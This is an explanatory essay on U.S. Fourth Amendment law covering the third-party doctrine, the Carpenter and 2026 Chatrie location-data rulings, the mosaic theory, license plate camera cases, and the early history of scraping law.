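In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the government had obtained about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was a search and that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed such searches without a warrant. The court compared an email provider to a post office or a phone company carrying a conversation. It distinguished the case from *United States v. Miller* (1976) because Miller's banks were the intended recipients of his checks, whereas Warshak's provider was only an intermediary, and his messages could contain anything. The court still upheld his conviction because the investigators had relied on the act in good faith.

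### Kerr's defense of the doctrine

The year before *Warshak*, Kerr published *The Case for the Third-Party Doctrine*, still the best-known argument for the rule. Crimes used to have a public part. A robber had to go to the victim, meet accomplices and carry the money somewhere, and officers could watch all of this without a warrant. Phones, banks and other intermediaries let a criminal do much of it from home. If the Fourth Amendment covered everything that passes through an intermediary, Kerr argued, criminals could hide the parts of a crime that had always been open to view, and the police would often lack the evidence they need to get a warrant. In *Smith*, anyone could see Smith's car and its plate when he drove past McDonough's house, but nobody on the street could see him call her. The pen register gave the police about as much information as a witness on the street would have.

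Kerr also valued the doctrine's clarity, because an officer applying it has to know only where information is. Without it, the officer might have to find out how each piece of information reached its present holder and whether anyone along the way had expected it to stay private.

The main reply is that company records reveal far more than the part of a person's life that used to be public. They show what people read and buy, and where they go after closing the front door, none of which an officer on the street could have seen. They also cover everyone, including the great majority who have committed no crime. Preventing criminals from hiding their movements might justify giving the police a substitute for the witness on the street, but not a complete history. In *Jones*, Sotomayor suggested that the Court might have to reconsider the doctrine, which she called "ill suited to the digital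 age". Kerr's own theory of equilibrium-adjustment, published two years after his defense of the doctrine, seems to support this reply, since a rule that once kept police power level may later increase it.

Even if a warrant were required, investigators with probable cause could still get the records. Kerr's worry applies to the early stage of a case, when the police need records to find a suspect.

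### Carpenter

Timothy Carpenter was a suspect in a series of Radio Shack robberies. Prosecutors used the 1986 act to obtain his cell-site location information (CSLI), the record of which towers his phone had connected to and when, from two phone carriers. The act required only reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to the investigation, a lower standard than probable cause. One carrier produced 127 days of data, with an average of 101 locations a day.

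In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held by five to four that the government's collection of Carpenter's cell-site location information (CSLI) from his carriers was a search. Chief Justice Roberts quoted Alito's remark in *Jones* that following someone for a long time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". Five justices had now accepted the cost argument in a binding opinion. They considered CSLI more invasive than a GPS tracker on a car because a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices, and because carriers log everyone's phone all the time, so the police can look back at the movements of a person they had no reason to follow at the time.

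Roberts gave two reasons for not applying the third-party doctrine. First, location records are "qualitatively different" from dialed numbers and bank records because they reveal much more. Second, phone users do not really share these records, because people need a phone to take part in modern life and the phone generates the records whatever its owner does.

Roberts called the decision narrow. It covered seven days or more of CSLI, and the Court expressed no view on shorter periods, live tracking, or requests for every phone that had used a particular tower. He wrote that *Miller* and *Smith* remained in force. The seven-day figure came from the amount of data prosecutors had ordered from the second carrier, and Roberts did not argue that six days of data would be harmless. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, called the cutoff arbitrary and pointed out that credit card records can reveal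 as much about a person's life as a phone's location. The appeals court later upheld Carpenter's conviction under the good-faith exception, as it had upheld Warshak's.

### Chatrie

*Chatrie*, the Virginia credit union case, tested the seven-day limit and the idea that people do not really share their location. On May 20, 2019, the robber gave a teller in Midlothian a note demanding $100,000, drew a gun, and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and cameras showed that he came from the direction of the church next door, apparently talking on a cell phone. More than three weeks later, the police still had not identified him.

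They turned to Location History, a Google service that logged a phone's position every two minutes or so by combining signals from Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth, cell towers and GPS. More than 500 million people had switched it on. A geofence warrant makes a company search such data for the phones that were in a given area at a given time. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020. The magistrate in Virginia approved a warrant with three steps, based on a procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement:

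1. Google gave the police anonymized locations for every phone within 150 meters of the credit union from half an hour before the robbery until half an hour after it. There were 19 users.
2. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied their anonymized movements, inside and outside the circle, over two hours.
3. The police chose three of the nine, and Google gave their names, email addresses and phone numbers.

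One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area right after it. The warrant provided only that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the data with what they knew about the crime. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the last two steps were plainly invalid. She noted that the officers first asked for more data on all 19 people and settled for nine only because Google insisted. Three of the nine had gone to or from places including homes, a school and a hospital.

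On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six to three that obtaining the Location History data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result. Kagan found Location History more revealing than the records in *Carpenter* on every measure. It placed Chatrie within about twenty meters, while cell-site records had placed Carpenter within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. It logged a phone's location about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on.

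The government mainly argued that two hours is too short to reveal much. At one reading every two minutes, two hours gives about 60 locations, whereas seven days at Carpenter's rate gives about 700. Kagan rejected any minimum period, because a single visit to a psychiatrist or a defense lawyer can be private, and police can draw a geofence around such an office or a political rally. She also argued that the amount of information has never decided whether there was a search, noting that the agents in *Katz* had recorded only 18 minutes of calls. The officers had picked their two hours with hindsight from a record of everything, which in Kagan's view makes a short request more useful to the police but no less intrusive.

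Kagan also asked whether, if tracking someone for six hours were not a search, an officer could request data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. *Knotts* did not help the government either, because the police in that case had used a crude beeper, and only on public roads. The government conceded that tracking someone into a private home, even for two hours, would "probably" be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered that officers cannot know in advance what they will find, so the legality of looking cannot depend on it.

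Gorsuch asked why it is a search to track a man digitally for an hour or two when an officer could tail him for as long without conducting one. The difference in price is a weak answer. At the rate Bankston and Soltani use, a five-car team costs $550 for two hours, which many departments could afford in a robbery case. But no team could have set out in June to follow someone in May, and the police did not know whom to follow. For this use of the data, the technology did something that had been impossible at any price, rather than making an expensive method cheap.

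On the third-party doctrine, the government argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location by turning on an optional service that only about a third of Google's account holders used. A three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, had accepted this argument in 2024. In a passage quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the panel emphasized that users could review, edit or delete the data and stop its collection at any time.

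Kagan drew the opposite conclusion from the same features. Because people consult and edit their Location History, she compared it to a personal journal, and to the emails, photographs and calendars that people regard as their own even though Google stores them. She also doubted that opting in was much of a choice. Google prompted users repeatedly, warned Android owners that their devices would not "work correctly" without the service, and did not say in that prompt how often it would record their location. Almost everything on a phone requires some kind of opt-in, so a rule that withdrew protection after every opt-in would leave little protected. Users therefore do not share private information, in the relevant sense, "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

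Gorsuch's property argument started from the word "effects" in the Fourth Amendment, which in 1791 covered most personal property. Google's terms called the data "your information", and Chatrie could edit it, export it, delete it and expect Google to keep others out. Virginia law treats computer data as property. Google held the data, but people who hand their car keys to a valet still own the car. Gorsuch thought Kagan's comparison with journals was this argument in other words. Jim Harper, who is drawn to this approach, wished more of the conservative justices had taken it up (*Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie*, 2026). One weakness is that if ownership depends partly on a company's terms of service, the company may be able to change its customers' constitutional protection by rewriting those terms.

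Alito's dissent began with the distinction he had drawn in *Jones* between brief and long tracking. He wrote that two hours of tracking around a bank could not expose the whole of anyone's life, and that Chatrie had opted in. He imagined a travel agency that records a customer's road trips in return for advice, and argued that nobody in the nineteenth century would have thought a subpoena to the agency was a search of the customer. He also accused the majority of making everything depend on whether police could easily get location information with technology that an earlier age did not have. This complaint is close to the cost argument. It describes much of Kagan's reasoning but leaves out the weight she gave to how personal the records were.

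Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Alito on the third-party doctrine but said she did not disagree with *Carpenter*. Justice Clarence Thomas joined Alito only in arguing that the Court should not have decided the case.

In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), Kerr also sided with the government. He accepted that people have Fourth Amendment rights in private online storage, but argued that Chatrie probably lacked the necessary control over these records, and that *Carpenter* did not help Chatrie because Chatrie had voluntarily turned the service on. He also urged the Court not to rely on the short duration of the data or on its anonymity in the early steps. The majority agreed with Kerr about duration but disagreed about whether users had really chosen to hand the information over.

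### After the ruling

Before the justices ruled, Google told the Court that it could no longer respond to geofence warrants for Location History because it had moved that data from its own servers to users' devices in July 2025. Apple, Uber and others had also received such warrants, but Google was the only company known to have complied. Alito cited Google's change as a reason not to hear the case. The change is a clear example of what Surden calls a structural constraint. It protects people whom the police have no cause to suspect, even if a warrant is valid, but Google could reverse it by moving the data back to its servers.

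The justices left the validity of the warrant to the appeals court. Chatrie argues that its first step was a general warrant, an open-ended authority to search that the Fourth Amendment forbids, because nobody had grounds to suspect most of the people inside the circle. The government answers that there was good reason to think Google's data would help identify the robber. Lower courts had already split. The Fifth Circuit (2024), which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that geofence warrants of this type are unconstitutional, but upheld the convictions before it because the police had acted in good faith. The full Fourth Circuit (2025) reheard Chatrie's case and divided seven to seven on whether there had been a search at all. It affirmed in one sentence. Chief Judge Albert Diaz relied only on good faith and thought it wiser not to decide the constitutional question.

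The case is now back before the Fourth Circuit. A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the court to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. In October the court scheduled argument, as Mealey's reported in *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026), and by December 2 it had turned to the warrant, the subject of Reason's *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie* (2026). The good-faith question is also open again. Chatrie wants the court to exclude everything the data led to, which could include a gun, his confession, and nearly $100,000 in bands bearing the teller's signature. He probably has to show that no reasonable officer would have relied on the warrant, which will be hard for the court to conclude after it split evenly on the more basic question.

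### What remains of the doctrine

The amount of information does not explain which records courts protect.

| Case | Records | Amount | A search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Miller* (1976) | Checks, deposit slips, statements | Under four months | No |
| *Smith* (1979) | Numbers dialed from one home | A call on the first day | No |
| *Warshak* (2010, appeals court) | Contents of emails | About 27,000 messages | Yes |
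| *Carpenter* (2018) | Cell-site location records | At least seven days | Yes |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google Location History | Two hours | Yes |

Some readers think little of the doctrine survives. Gorsuch asked whether the majority meant to give it "a quiet burial" by exempting whatever people share through smartphone apps. Alito, in a passage no other justice joined, asked whether the police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. People routinely do these things on their phones, and the records can reveal as much as a person's movements. On this reading, the narrow limits of *Chatrie* will last no longer than the limits of *Carpenter*, which lasted eight years.

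The opposite view is that the law on ordinary business records has not changed. The holding covers only phone location information. Kagan distinguished *Miller* and *Smith* without criticizing them, and lower courts must follow a directly applicable Supreme Court decision until the Court overrules it. A defendant who objects to a subpoena for bank statements will still lose. Law & Liberty's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy* describes Kagan's opinion as a near-mechanical application of *Carpenter*, which suggests a modest step. The law firm Paul, Weiss presents it as a broader one in *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

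The second view is right about the law as it stands, and the first is probably right about the reasoning. Kagan's comparison with journals and photographs suggests a workable line between what a company stores for its customers and what it writes down about them. That line would protect email and documents but not a shop's sales ledger. But CSLI is a record carriers make about their customers, who never look at it, and *Carpenter* protects it anyway because it is revealing and unavoidable. Search histories and conversations with AI assistants do not fit neatly on either side, and neither do license plate sightings, which drivers never gave to anyone in the ordinary sense. Judges deciding those cases can choose which of the Court's reasons to emphasize.

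On the Court's own tests, the doctrine is hardest to defend for bank records. Brennan observed in 1976 that hardly anyone can live without a bank account. A statement that once listed a few checks now lists every coffee and train fare its owner paid for by card, yet it remains in the same legal category. Alito wondered whether the police would need a warrant for location data from a service like Apple Pay. They generally need one to learn from a phone's location history that its owner was in a particular pharmacy at 4:15, but they can still subpoena the bank's record of what the owner paid there that afternoon.

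## The mosaic theory and the adding up of observations

A detective learns little from one pharmacy receipt, but a year of them may show which illness the customer has, when it got worse and who collects the medicine. Some judges think this difference should matter legally. Under the mosaic theory, observations that are not searches individually can amount to a search when the police combine enough of them.

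The mosaic theory gets its name from national security cases, in which government lawyers refused to release apparently harmless documents because a foreign intelligence service might piece them together. Defendants have since used the same argument against the government.

### The argument in *Maynard*

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, brought the theory into search law in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the GPS case that later reached the Supreme Court as *Jones*. Lawrence Maynard managed Antoine Jones's nightclub and stood trial with him. Prosecutors combined four weeks of tracking data with phone records to link Jones to a house where the drug ring kept cocaine and cash. The appeals court upheld Maynard's conviction but reversed Jones's, because the case against Jones depended on the tracking.

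Judge Douglas Ginsburg's opinion comes down to four steps:

1. A month of someone's movements reveals far more than any of the trips that make it up.
2. Strangers may see any one trip, but no stranger would see them all.
3. A person can therefore reasonably expect the whole month to stay private, even though each trip was open to view.
4. So the police carry out a search when they collect the whole month.

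To support the first step, Ginsburg pointed out that someone who knows all of a person's travels can work out whether that person is a weekly churchgoer, a heavy drinker or an unfaithful husband, "and not just one such fact about a person, but all such facts". Chief Judge David Sentelle, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that a driver's expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, and that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero".

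Sentelle is wrong because much of the information lies in the relations between sightings. Two sightings of a car outside the same clinic, a week apart, suggest a course of treatment, while a single sighting does not. Most pairs of sightings mean nothing, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of sightings. Ten sightings make 45 pairs and sixty make 1,770.

The second step depends on the word "would". In *Knotts*, the beeper case, the Supreme Court had considered what anyone who wanted to look could have seen. Ginsburg considered what people expect others actually to do, as the Court had in *Bond v. United States* (2000). In that case, a Border Patrol agent squeezed a bus passenger's soft bag and felt a brick of drugs. The Court held that this was a search, because passengers expect others to push their bags aside but not to feel them for what is inside.

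The third step is the weakest. A detective who happens to pass the same car thirty times in a month learns something the driver had no reason to expect anyone to know, but hardly anyone would call that a search. The step also depends on what strangers usually do, which changes once cameras record every car.

The mosaic theory overlaps with the argument from cost, because expense is part of the reason no stranger would follow someone for a month. But a five-car team following Jones would have learned about as much as the tracker recorded, so if what matters is how much the police learn, the team's log is equally troubling. Ginsburg declined to decide whether a month of visual surveillance would be a search. A cheap device that takes a single reading creates no mosaic. The theory also differs from protecting a type of record. *Warshak* protects one stored email as fully as 27,000, whereas the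 outcome under the mosaic theory depends on how many observations the police collect.

### Kerr's objections

In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), Kerr accepted *Maynard*'s aim of restoring a balance that GPS had upset, but he urged courts to reject the mosaic theory. Judges had always classified police conduct one step at a time, such as the opening of a door and then the opening of a drawer. Kerr thought that classifying a whole series of steps would raise questions that judges could not answer consistently.

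The mosaic theory leaves unclear when a mosaic begins. Ginsburg gave no number of days, and neither did Alito in *Jones*, where Scalia complained that nobody had explained why four weeks was "surely" too long. An officer tracking a car therefore can't tell on which day the tracking becomes unlawful. Kerr also noticed that the judges who favored the theory applied different tests. Ginsburg considered what a stranger would see, Alito what people expect the police to do, and Sotomayor how much the government could learn about people's private lives.

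Alito replied that police who are unsure can always get a warrant. Courts also accept numerical limits elsewhere, such as the forty-eight hours within which a judge must normally review an arrest made without a warrant. The law professor Christopher Slobogin drafted a statute that would require probable cause for tracking a person in public for more than forty-eight hours in total, and less suspicion for shorter periods. *When Enough Is Enough* (2014), by Steven Bellovin and colleagues, draws on machine learning to offer the explanation that Scalia found missing, since researchers can measure how much better a program predicts people's movements as it receives more days of data. These replies show that a court or legislature could draw a line, but they are less convincing on whether judges working case by case would draw the same one.

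Kerr also doubted that anyone could say which surveillance methods should be added together. Suppose agents use a GPS tracker for three days, watch the suspect's house for a week and collect a month of dialed numbers. None of these is long enough to count as a search on its own, but together they may reveal as much as four weeks of GPS tracking. In *The Right to Quantitative Privacy* (2013), David Gray and Danielle Citron propose avoiding this problem by classifying the technology instead of the investigation. Using a technology would be a search if it makes broad and indiscriminate surveillance possible. This test is easier to apply, but it gives up on adding observations together, because even brief use would count.

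A court that finds a mosaic must still decide which evidence to exclude. If tracking became a search on the tenth day and the useful evidence dates from the second, excluding everything penalizes the police for something that was lawful when they did it. Excluding only the later days gives the defendant no useful remedy, although the early days were part of the mosaic too. A defender of the theory can answer that the collection is one search and that all of it should be excluded. This answer works better for a database than for a tracker, because an officer who requests a month of past records makes a single decision and knows beforehand how much the request covers.

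### Sixty sightings of one car

Suppose that roadside cameras photographed a car sixty times in a month, and that the police may look at any one photograph without a warrant.

An officer who enters the plate number and asks for the last thirty days gets all sixty sightings at once, so nobody has to work out at what point they became a mosaic. Even a judge who follows Kerr's step-by-step method has to classify a single step that disclosed a month of travel.

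The officer could instead divide the month into sixty twelve-hour periods and run a separate query for each. A judge who considers each query alone would find no search, though the officer ends up with the same sixty photographs. Splitting the request would once have been tedious, but software can do it instantly. A judge who adds the queries together avoids that problem but has to choose a limit. If the limit is forty sightings, the forty-first photograph is unlawful even though it is no more revealing than the fortieth. If sixty officers each ran one query for unrelated reasons, it seems odd to hold any of them responsible for the total.

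Suppose that a city, a county and a state agency each hold twenty of the sixty sightings. Twenty sightings make 190 pairs, so the three agencies separately hold 570 of the 1,770 pairs, and they can compare the other 1,200 only by sharing their records. None of them has the mosaic until they share. Sharing takes nothing new from the driver, and search law mostly regulates obtaining information rather than working out what it reveals. Courts often treat officers on the same team as sharing their knowledge when that helps establish probable cause, so a defendant could argue that courts should also combine the officers' knowledge when deciding whether it makes up a mosaic. That argument is weaker where the agencies were not working together, and software that combines many government datasets will make such cases more common.

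### What *Chatrie* did to the theory

Before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, the mosaic theory had helped the government. The Fourth Circuit panel that ruled against Chatrie in 2024 cited *Maynard* and reasoned, in a passage quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, that one trip viewed in isolation could not reveal what he did repeatedly. The theory protects a collection of observations because together they reveal more than each does alone, so the police can argue that they may collect just a few.

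The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument when it refused to set a minimum period. Kagan's objections to such a period include several difficulties Kerr raised in 2012. She also asked whether a federal and a state investigation of the same crime would get double the data, a question that resembles the example of the three agencies.

The law firm Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice. That is probably right for phone location, since courts no longer need to count observations. But the theory still matters where a single observation is not a search, especially on public roads. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* without overruling it, and *Carpenter* expressly declined to question the use of conventional security cameras. If one photograph of a passing car is not a search, a driver who objects to sixty of them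 has to explain why the number matters.

Drivers can also borrow Kagan's point that a short request from a record of everything is no less intrusive than a long one. Applied to license plates, this would make any query of a large enough database a search, even if it returned one photograph. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, whose lawyers litigated *Chatrie*, tells its members to argue that if people have privacy inside a private place, they should also have some when they enter and leave it. That argument goes further than Kagan's opinion, much of which depends on the phone's presence indoors, where a roadside camera does not track anyone.

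After *Chatrie*, a judge can either count sightings on public roads, using the kind of threshold Kagan called unworkable for phones, or decide whether the database is comprehensive enough to make every query a search.

### Baltimore's planes

The Fourth Circuit had already dealt with a very large database in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Baltimore's police had hired a company to fly planes with cameras that covered about 90 percent of the city for an estimated twelve hours a day. The company stored the images for forty-five days, or longer if they were needed as evidence. People and cars appeared only as blurred dots. By the time the full court ruled, the city had stopped the flights after what it called mixed results, but it still held some of the images.

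Few cases suit the mosaic theory better, because a single image revealed almost nothing about anybody. A narrow majority of the court held that looking at the stored data was a search. The majority accepted that people expect security cameras on city streets and that an officer may stake out a house or tail someone for a time, but it thought that recording everyone's outdoor movements in daylight for forty-five days went beyond anything the police could ordinarily do. The planes could not track people at night and sometimes did not fly in bad weather, so the record had gaps of many hours. The majority still compared the surveillance to putting an ankle monitor on every person in the city, at least while they were outdoors by day.

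The police needed other information to identify the person behind a dot, so the city argued that the court was adding separate methods together, which is Kerr's grouping problem. The majority answered that the aerial data alone made the deductions possible, and that the search therefore took place when the police looked at that data. A court that follows this approach judges one technology at a time. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson dissented, arguing that cities need room to experiment with ways of reducing crime.

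The ruling concerned access to images the police already had. It did not decide whether taking them was a search, and that question became important in Norfolk.

### Norfolk's cameras

Two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued Norfolk, Virginia, over its Flock cameras, a type of automated license plate reader (ALPR). The city has 176 of them in 75 clusters, mostly at busy intersections and near freeway ramps. Police can search by plate, by features such as a roof rack or a bumper sticker, or for every car that passed a given camera. Private owners also share 43 cameras with the police. Flock keeps the records for twenty-one days, down from thirty before a Virginia statute took effect in July 2025.

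Over four and a half months in early 2025, the cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. Both were among the 5 percent of vehicles the system recorded most. On average, it captured a full match of each plate two or three times a day. On days with several matches, they were typically miles apart and separated by 45 to 50 minutes. Nobody had looked up either driver except in connection with the lawsuit.

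In January 2026, Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city. He held that the drivers had standing to challenge the photographing of their cars, which happened every day, but not searches of the database, because nobody had searched it for them and probably nobody would. Davis thought a challenge to the photographing alone would fail, since photographs that nobody looks at reveal nothing about anyone's movements. He still considered what the database could reveal if someone searched it.

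Davis found that Norfolk's cameras could not reveal the whole of anyone's movements. Carpenter's phone had produced 101 location records a day, thirty to fifty times as many as the cameras produced. Norfolk has about 1,700 miles of road, and the cameras cover 75 spots. Davis imagined laying a sheet of black paper over one of Baltimore's aerial images and punching 75 holes in it. The cameras generally did not show where a trip began or ended, or where the driver stopped. He agreed with other judges that a camera system could become too intrusive at some point, but wrote that in Norfolk the answer was "not today".

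The drivers had also argued that police could combine a few sightings with other evidence to reconstruct their movements. Their experts showed that computer models could use the sightings to estimate the route a driver had probably taken. Davis rejected this theory. He reasoned that the more police work it takes to fill the gaps, the less the cameras can be said to have captured all of a driver's movements. He distinguished Baltimore's planes, which had recorded people's actual movements.

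His reasoning fits the Fourth Circuit's approach of judging one technology at a time, but it makes the result depend on how well someone can infer what happened between two sightings. An officer with a map might infer very little from three sightings a day, while a good model might infer much more. Davis treats the model's output as an estimate and the planes' images as a record. This difference is real but matters less to the driver as the estimates improve.

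*Chatrie*, decided five months later, raises a more immediate problem for the ruling. Davis accepted that a camera next to a church could identify everyone who attended it, but he thought this no worse than a lawful police camera on a pole outside, because it exposed only one fact about each person. Kagan considered one such fact reason enough to protect even brief phone data. A Norfolk officer's request for every car that passed one camera in a given hour is much like a geofence request, though limited to the road.

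The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit. The Innocence Project and a center at New York University's law school argue in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in April, that the cameras expose innocent drivers to wrongful arrest and that Norfolk put most of them in majority-Black neighborhoods. If the cameras are concentrated that way, Davis's test would protect some residents sooner than others, because a database approaches a complete record first for people who live where the cameras are densest. Smalley reported in October that the appeal was still pending.

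The Virginia Court of Appeals had reached Davis's conclusion about the same cameras three months earlier, in October 2025. It reversed a trial judge's ruling that police needed a warrant to search Norfolk's database, finding the cameras less intrusive than the cell towers in *Carpenter* or the planes in Baltimore.

### License plate rulings after *Chatrie*

In September 2026, Judge Virginia Phillips, a federal judge in California, issued the first ruling on plate readers after *Chatrie* that Kerr knew of. Police investigating two kidnappings had searched the Flock databases of Culver City and Carson and obtained four photographs of the defendant's car from each. Phillips held in *United States v. Riley* that this was not a Fourth Amendment search, because eight photographs could not create an all-encompassing record or show whom the defendant associated with. Kerr, writing in Reason, described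 the ruling without endorsing it and thought there was good reason to expect *Chatrie* to change how courts treat plate readers.

On October 1, Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, reached the opposite conclusion in Melisa Kyle's case. The deputy had entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for searching Flock's database. In Smalley's account, the unsignaled lane change came before the search, but Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) quotes Hill's finding that when the deputy ran the queries, he knew only that the car had a California plate. The results showed the car traveling from Oklahoma toward the California-Arizona border, then back east.

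Hill's argument closely follows the second step of *Maynard*. She wrote that friends might mention seeing you drive past the store last week, but nobody expects a stranger to produce a log, with photographs, of everywhere their car has been for thirty days. She answered the objection that the car was in public by pointing out that cell phones also move through public places in plain view. Hill acknowledged that the cameras recorded less detail than a phone does, but she thought they became a constitutional problem when the police could passively catalog people's whereabouts over an extended period and use the information for any purpose. She did not rule out every warrantless search of a plate database.

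In November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, refused to suppress Flock evidence against a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. The defendant had relied on Hill's ruling, which Lewis found unpersuasive. According to Sanders, Lewis reasoned that a driver has to pass a camera before it records anything, and that each record is only a "snapshot" of a car on a public road. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* makes a similar argument, contrasting the company's cameras with the phone records in *Carpenter*. Flock has an obvious interest in the question, but most judges have agreed with it.

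| Case | What the police had | Amount | A search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beautiful Struggle* (2021, appeals court) | Aerial images of about 90% of Baltimore, kept 45 days | Nearly all outdoor movement in daylight | Yes |
| *Schmidt* (January 2026) | Plate records from 75 places in Norfolk, kept 21 days | Two or three sightings a day | No |
| *Riley* (September 2026) | Plate records from two California cities | Four photographs from each | No |
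| Kyle's case (October 2026) | Plate records from several states over a month | More than fifty sightings | Yes |
| Alabama case (November 2026) | Flock records of a suspect's car | "A small amount" in the judge's words | No |

### Where the judges disagree

Hill and Davis reach different results, but under both, one photograph of a license plate is not a search and a sufficiently complete record of someone's movements would be. They differ on how complete the record must be. Davis requires all or nearly all of a person's movements, while in Hill it was enough that police could look back over an extended period, even with large gaps.

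The number of sightings does not explain the different results. Kyle was sighted fifty times in a month, which is fewer than two a day. Schmidt and Arrington lost even though their records were denser. At two or three sightings a day, a search of Norfolk's database for either of them would have returned between 42 and 63 in twenty-one days. Kyle's sightings covered several states, though, and a deputy had looked her up without suspecting her of any serious crime, so she could object to the query, which Schmidt and Arrington could not.

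The judges also measure different things. Phillips counted the photographs the police obtained, and Lewis also stressed how little the cameras collect and keep. Davis considered what Norfolk's whole system could reveal, while Hill considered a national network. Innocence Project cites Flock's claim that it captures more than twenty billion plates a month across forty-nine states. On this point *Chatrie* supports Davis and Hill over Phillips, because Kagan refused to let the government rely on how little it had taken. It does not settle whether a network of roadside cameras is comprehensive enough to compare with Google's records.

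There is also disagreement over technology that does not exist yet. Hill worried that police might one day have a fleet of drones that never missed a car. Lewis replied that courts must rule on the facts as they are, and Davis had taken the same position. The Supreme Court did look ahead in *Kyllo*, the thermal imaging case, where it wanted a rule that would take account of more advanced devices already in development. But *Kyllo* concerned the inside of a home, where using the existing device was already a search, so it is weak support for restricting a camera on a highway because of what later cameras may do.

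Waiting also has drawbacks, because under Davis's test a police department's searches can become unlawful when the city installs more cameras, even if no officer does anything differently. In a footnote, he considered a city with a camera at every street corner along a route and thought the result there might follow the separate opinions in *Jones*, but he did not say how many corners it would take. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio had the same difficulty in a 2025 case about a string of robberies. It called the question close and difficult, and admitted the evidence. Its survey of earlier cases, which the case note *N.D.Ohio* reproduces, ranges from two images to a single Flock query that returned 2,500 results, the system's maximum.

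Commentators disagree about the trend. Law professor Tokson's *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) argues that recent federal and state cases suggest the cameras are unconstitutional, and reports that more than eighty cities have canceled their plate reader contracts or declined to renew them. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) says the challengers are unlikely to win. None of the three federal trial rulings since *Chatrie* binds any other court. The Eleventh Circuit, whose decisions do bind the federal courts in Alabama, heard argument on plate readers in July and had not ruled by mid-September.

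## Scraping law and the copying of websites by machine

Scraping is the automated copying of content from websites. A scraper requests a page the same way a browser does when a person clicks a link, saves the page, and moves on to the next one. Like license plate cameras, which record what anyone standing by the road could see, scrapers copy what any visitor to a website could read. Site owners who want to stop them have tried property law, hacking law, contract and copyright.

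Most of the trouble in scraping law comes from the word "public". A company that puts a page on the open web expects strangers to read it, and for a long time it had little reason to care how many pages each of them read. A person who spends a minute on each profile gets through 480 in an eight-hour day. When Meta sued the data seller Bright Data, it complained that Bright Data had offered 615 million Instagram records for $860,000, or about seven for a cent. At that rate of reading, one person would need about 3,500 years to get through that many profiles. The rule that a public page is open to everyone did not need a limit on volume, because nobody had time to read very many pages.

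### Trespass to a server

In the late 1990s Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees, ran a site where shoppers could search more than a hundred online auction sites at once. To keep its copy of eBay's listings current, its programs visited eBay about 100,000 times a day. eBay would let Bidder's Edge query its site whenever a shopper searched, but Bidder's Edge wanted to collect the listings in advance. When talks failed, eBay blocked 169 internet addresses. Bidder's Edge switched to rotating proxy servers, which hide where a request comes from.

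eBay compared this to sending 100,000 robots a day into a competitor's store to check prices. Judge Ronald Whyte (2000), in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc*, thought the comparison misleading, because the robots would have made up fewer than two in every hundred customers and nobody would have seen them. eBay could not point to any breakdown or extra expense that Bidder's Edge had caused. Whyte nevertheless ordered the company to stop all automated queries that eBay had not approved in writing. He relied on trespass to chattels. If he let Bidder's Edge continue, he reasoned, other companies would copy it, and together they could slow the site or crash it.

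Whyte added up crawlers, most of which did not exist yet, much as the court in *Maynard* added up sightings of a car. This dealt with the problem of volume, but it held one company responsible for what others might do.

Three years later, the Supreme Court of California limited the claim in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six mass emails criticizing the company's employment practices to as many as 35,000 employee addresses. Intel tried to block the messages and then sued. The court ruled for Hamidi because Intel's computers had worked as intended. Employees had lost time reading and discussing the emails, but the court reasoned that this did not injure the computers, just as an unpleasant letter does not injure a mailbox. It distinguished earlier cases in which junk mail had clogged an internet provider's machines, and it noted that *eBay*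 had rested partly on the risk that others would imitate the defendant. In California, then, a scraper commits this kind of trespass only if it impairs a computer or threatens to do so.

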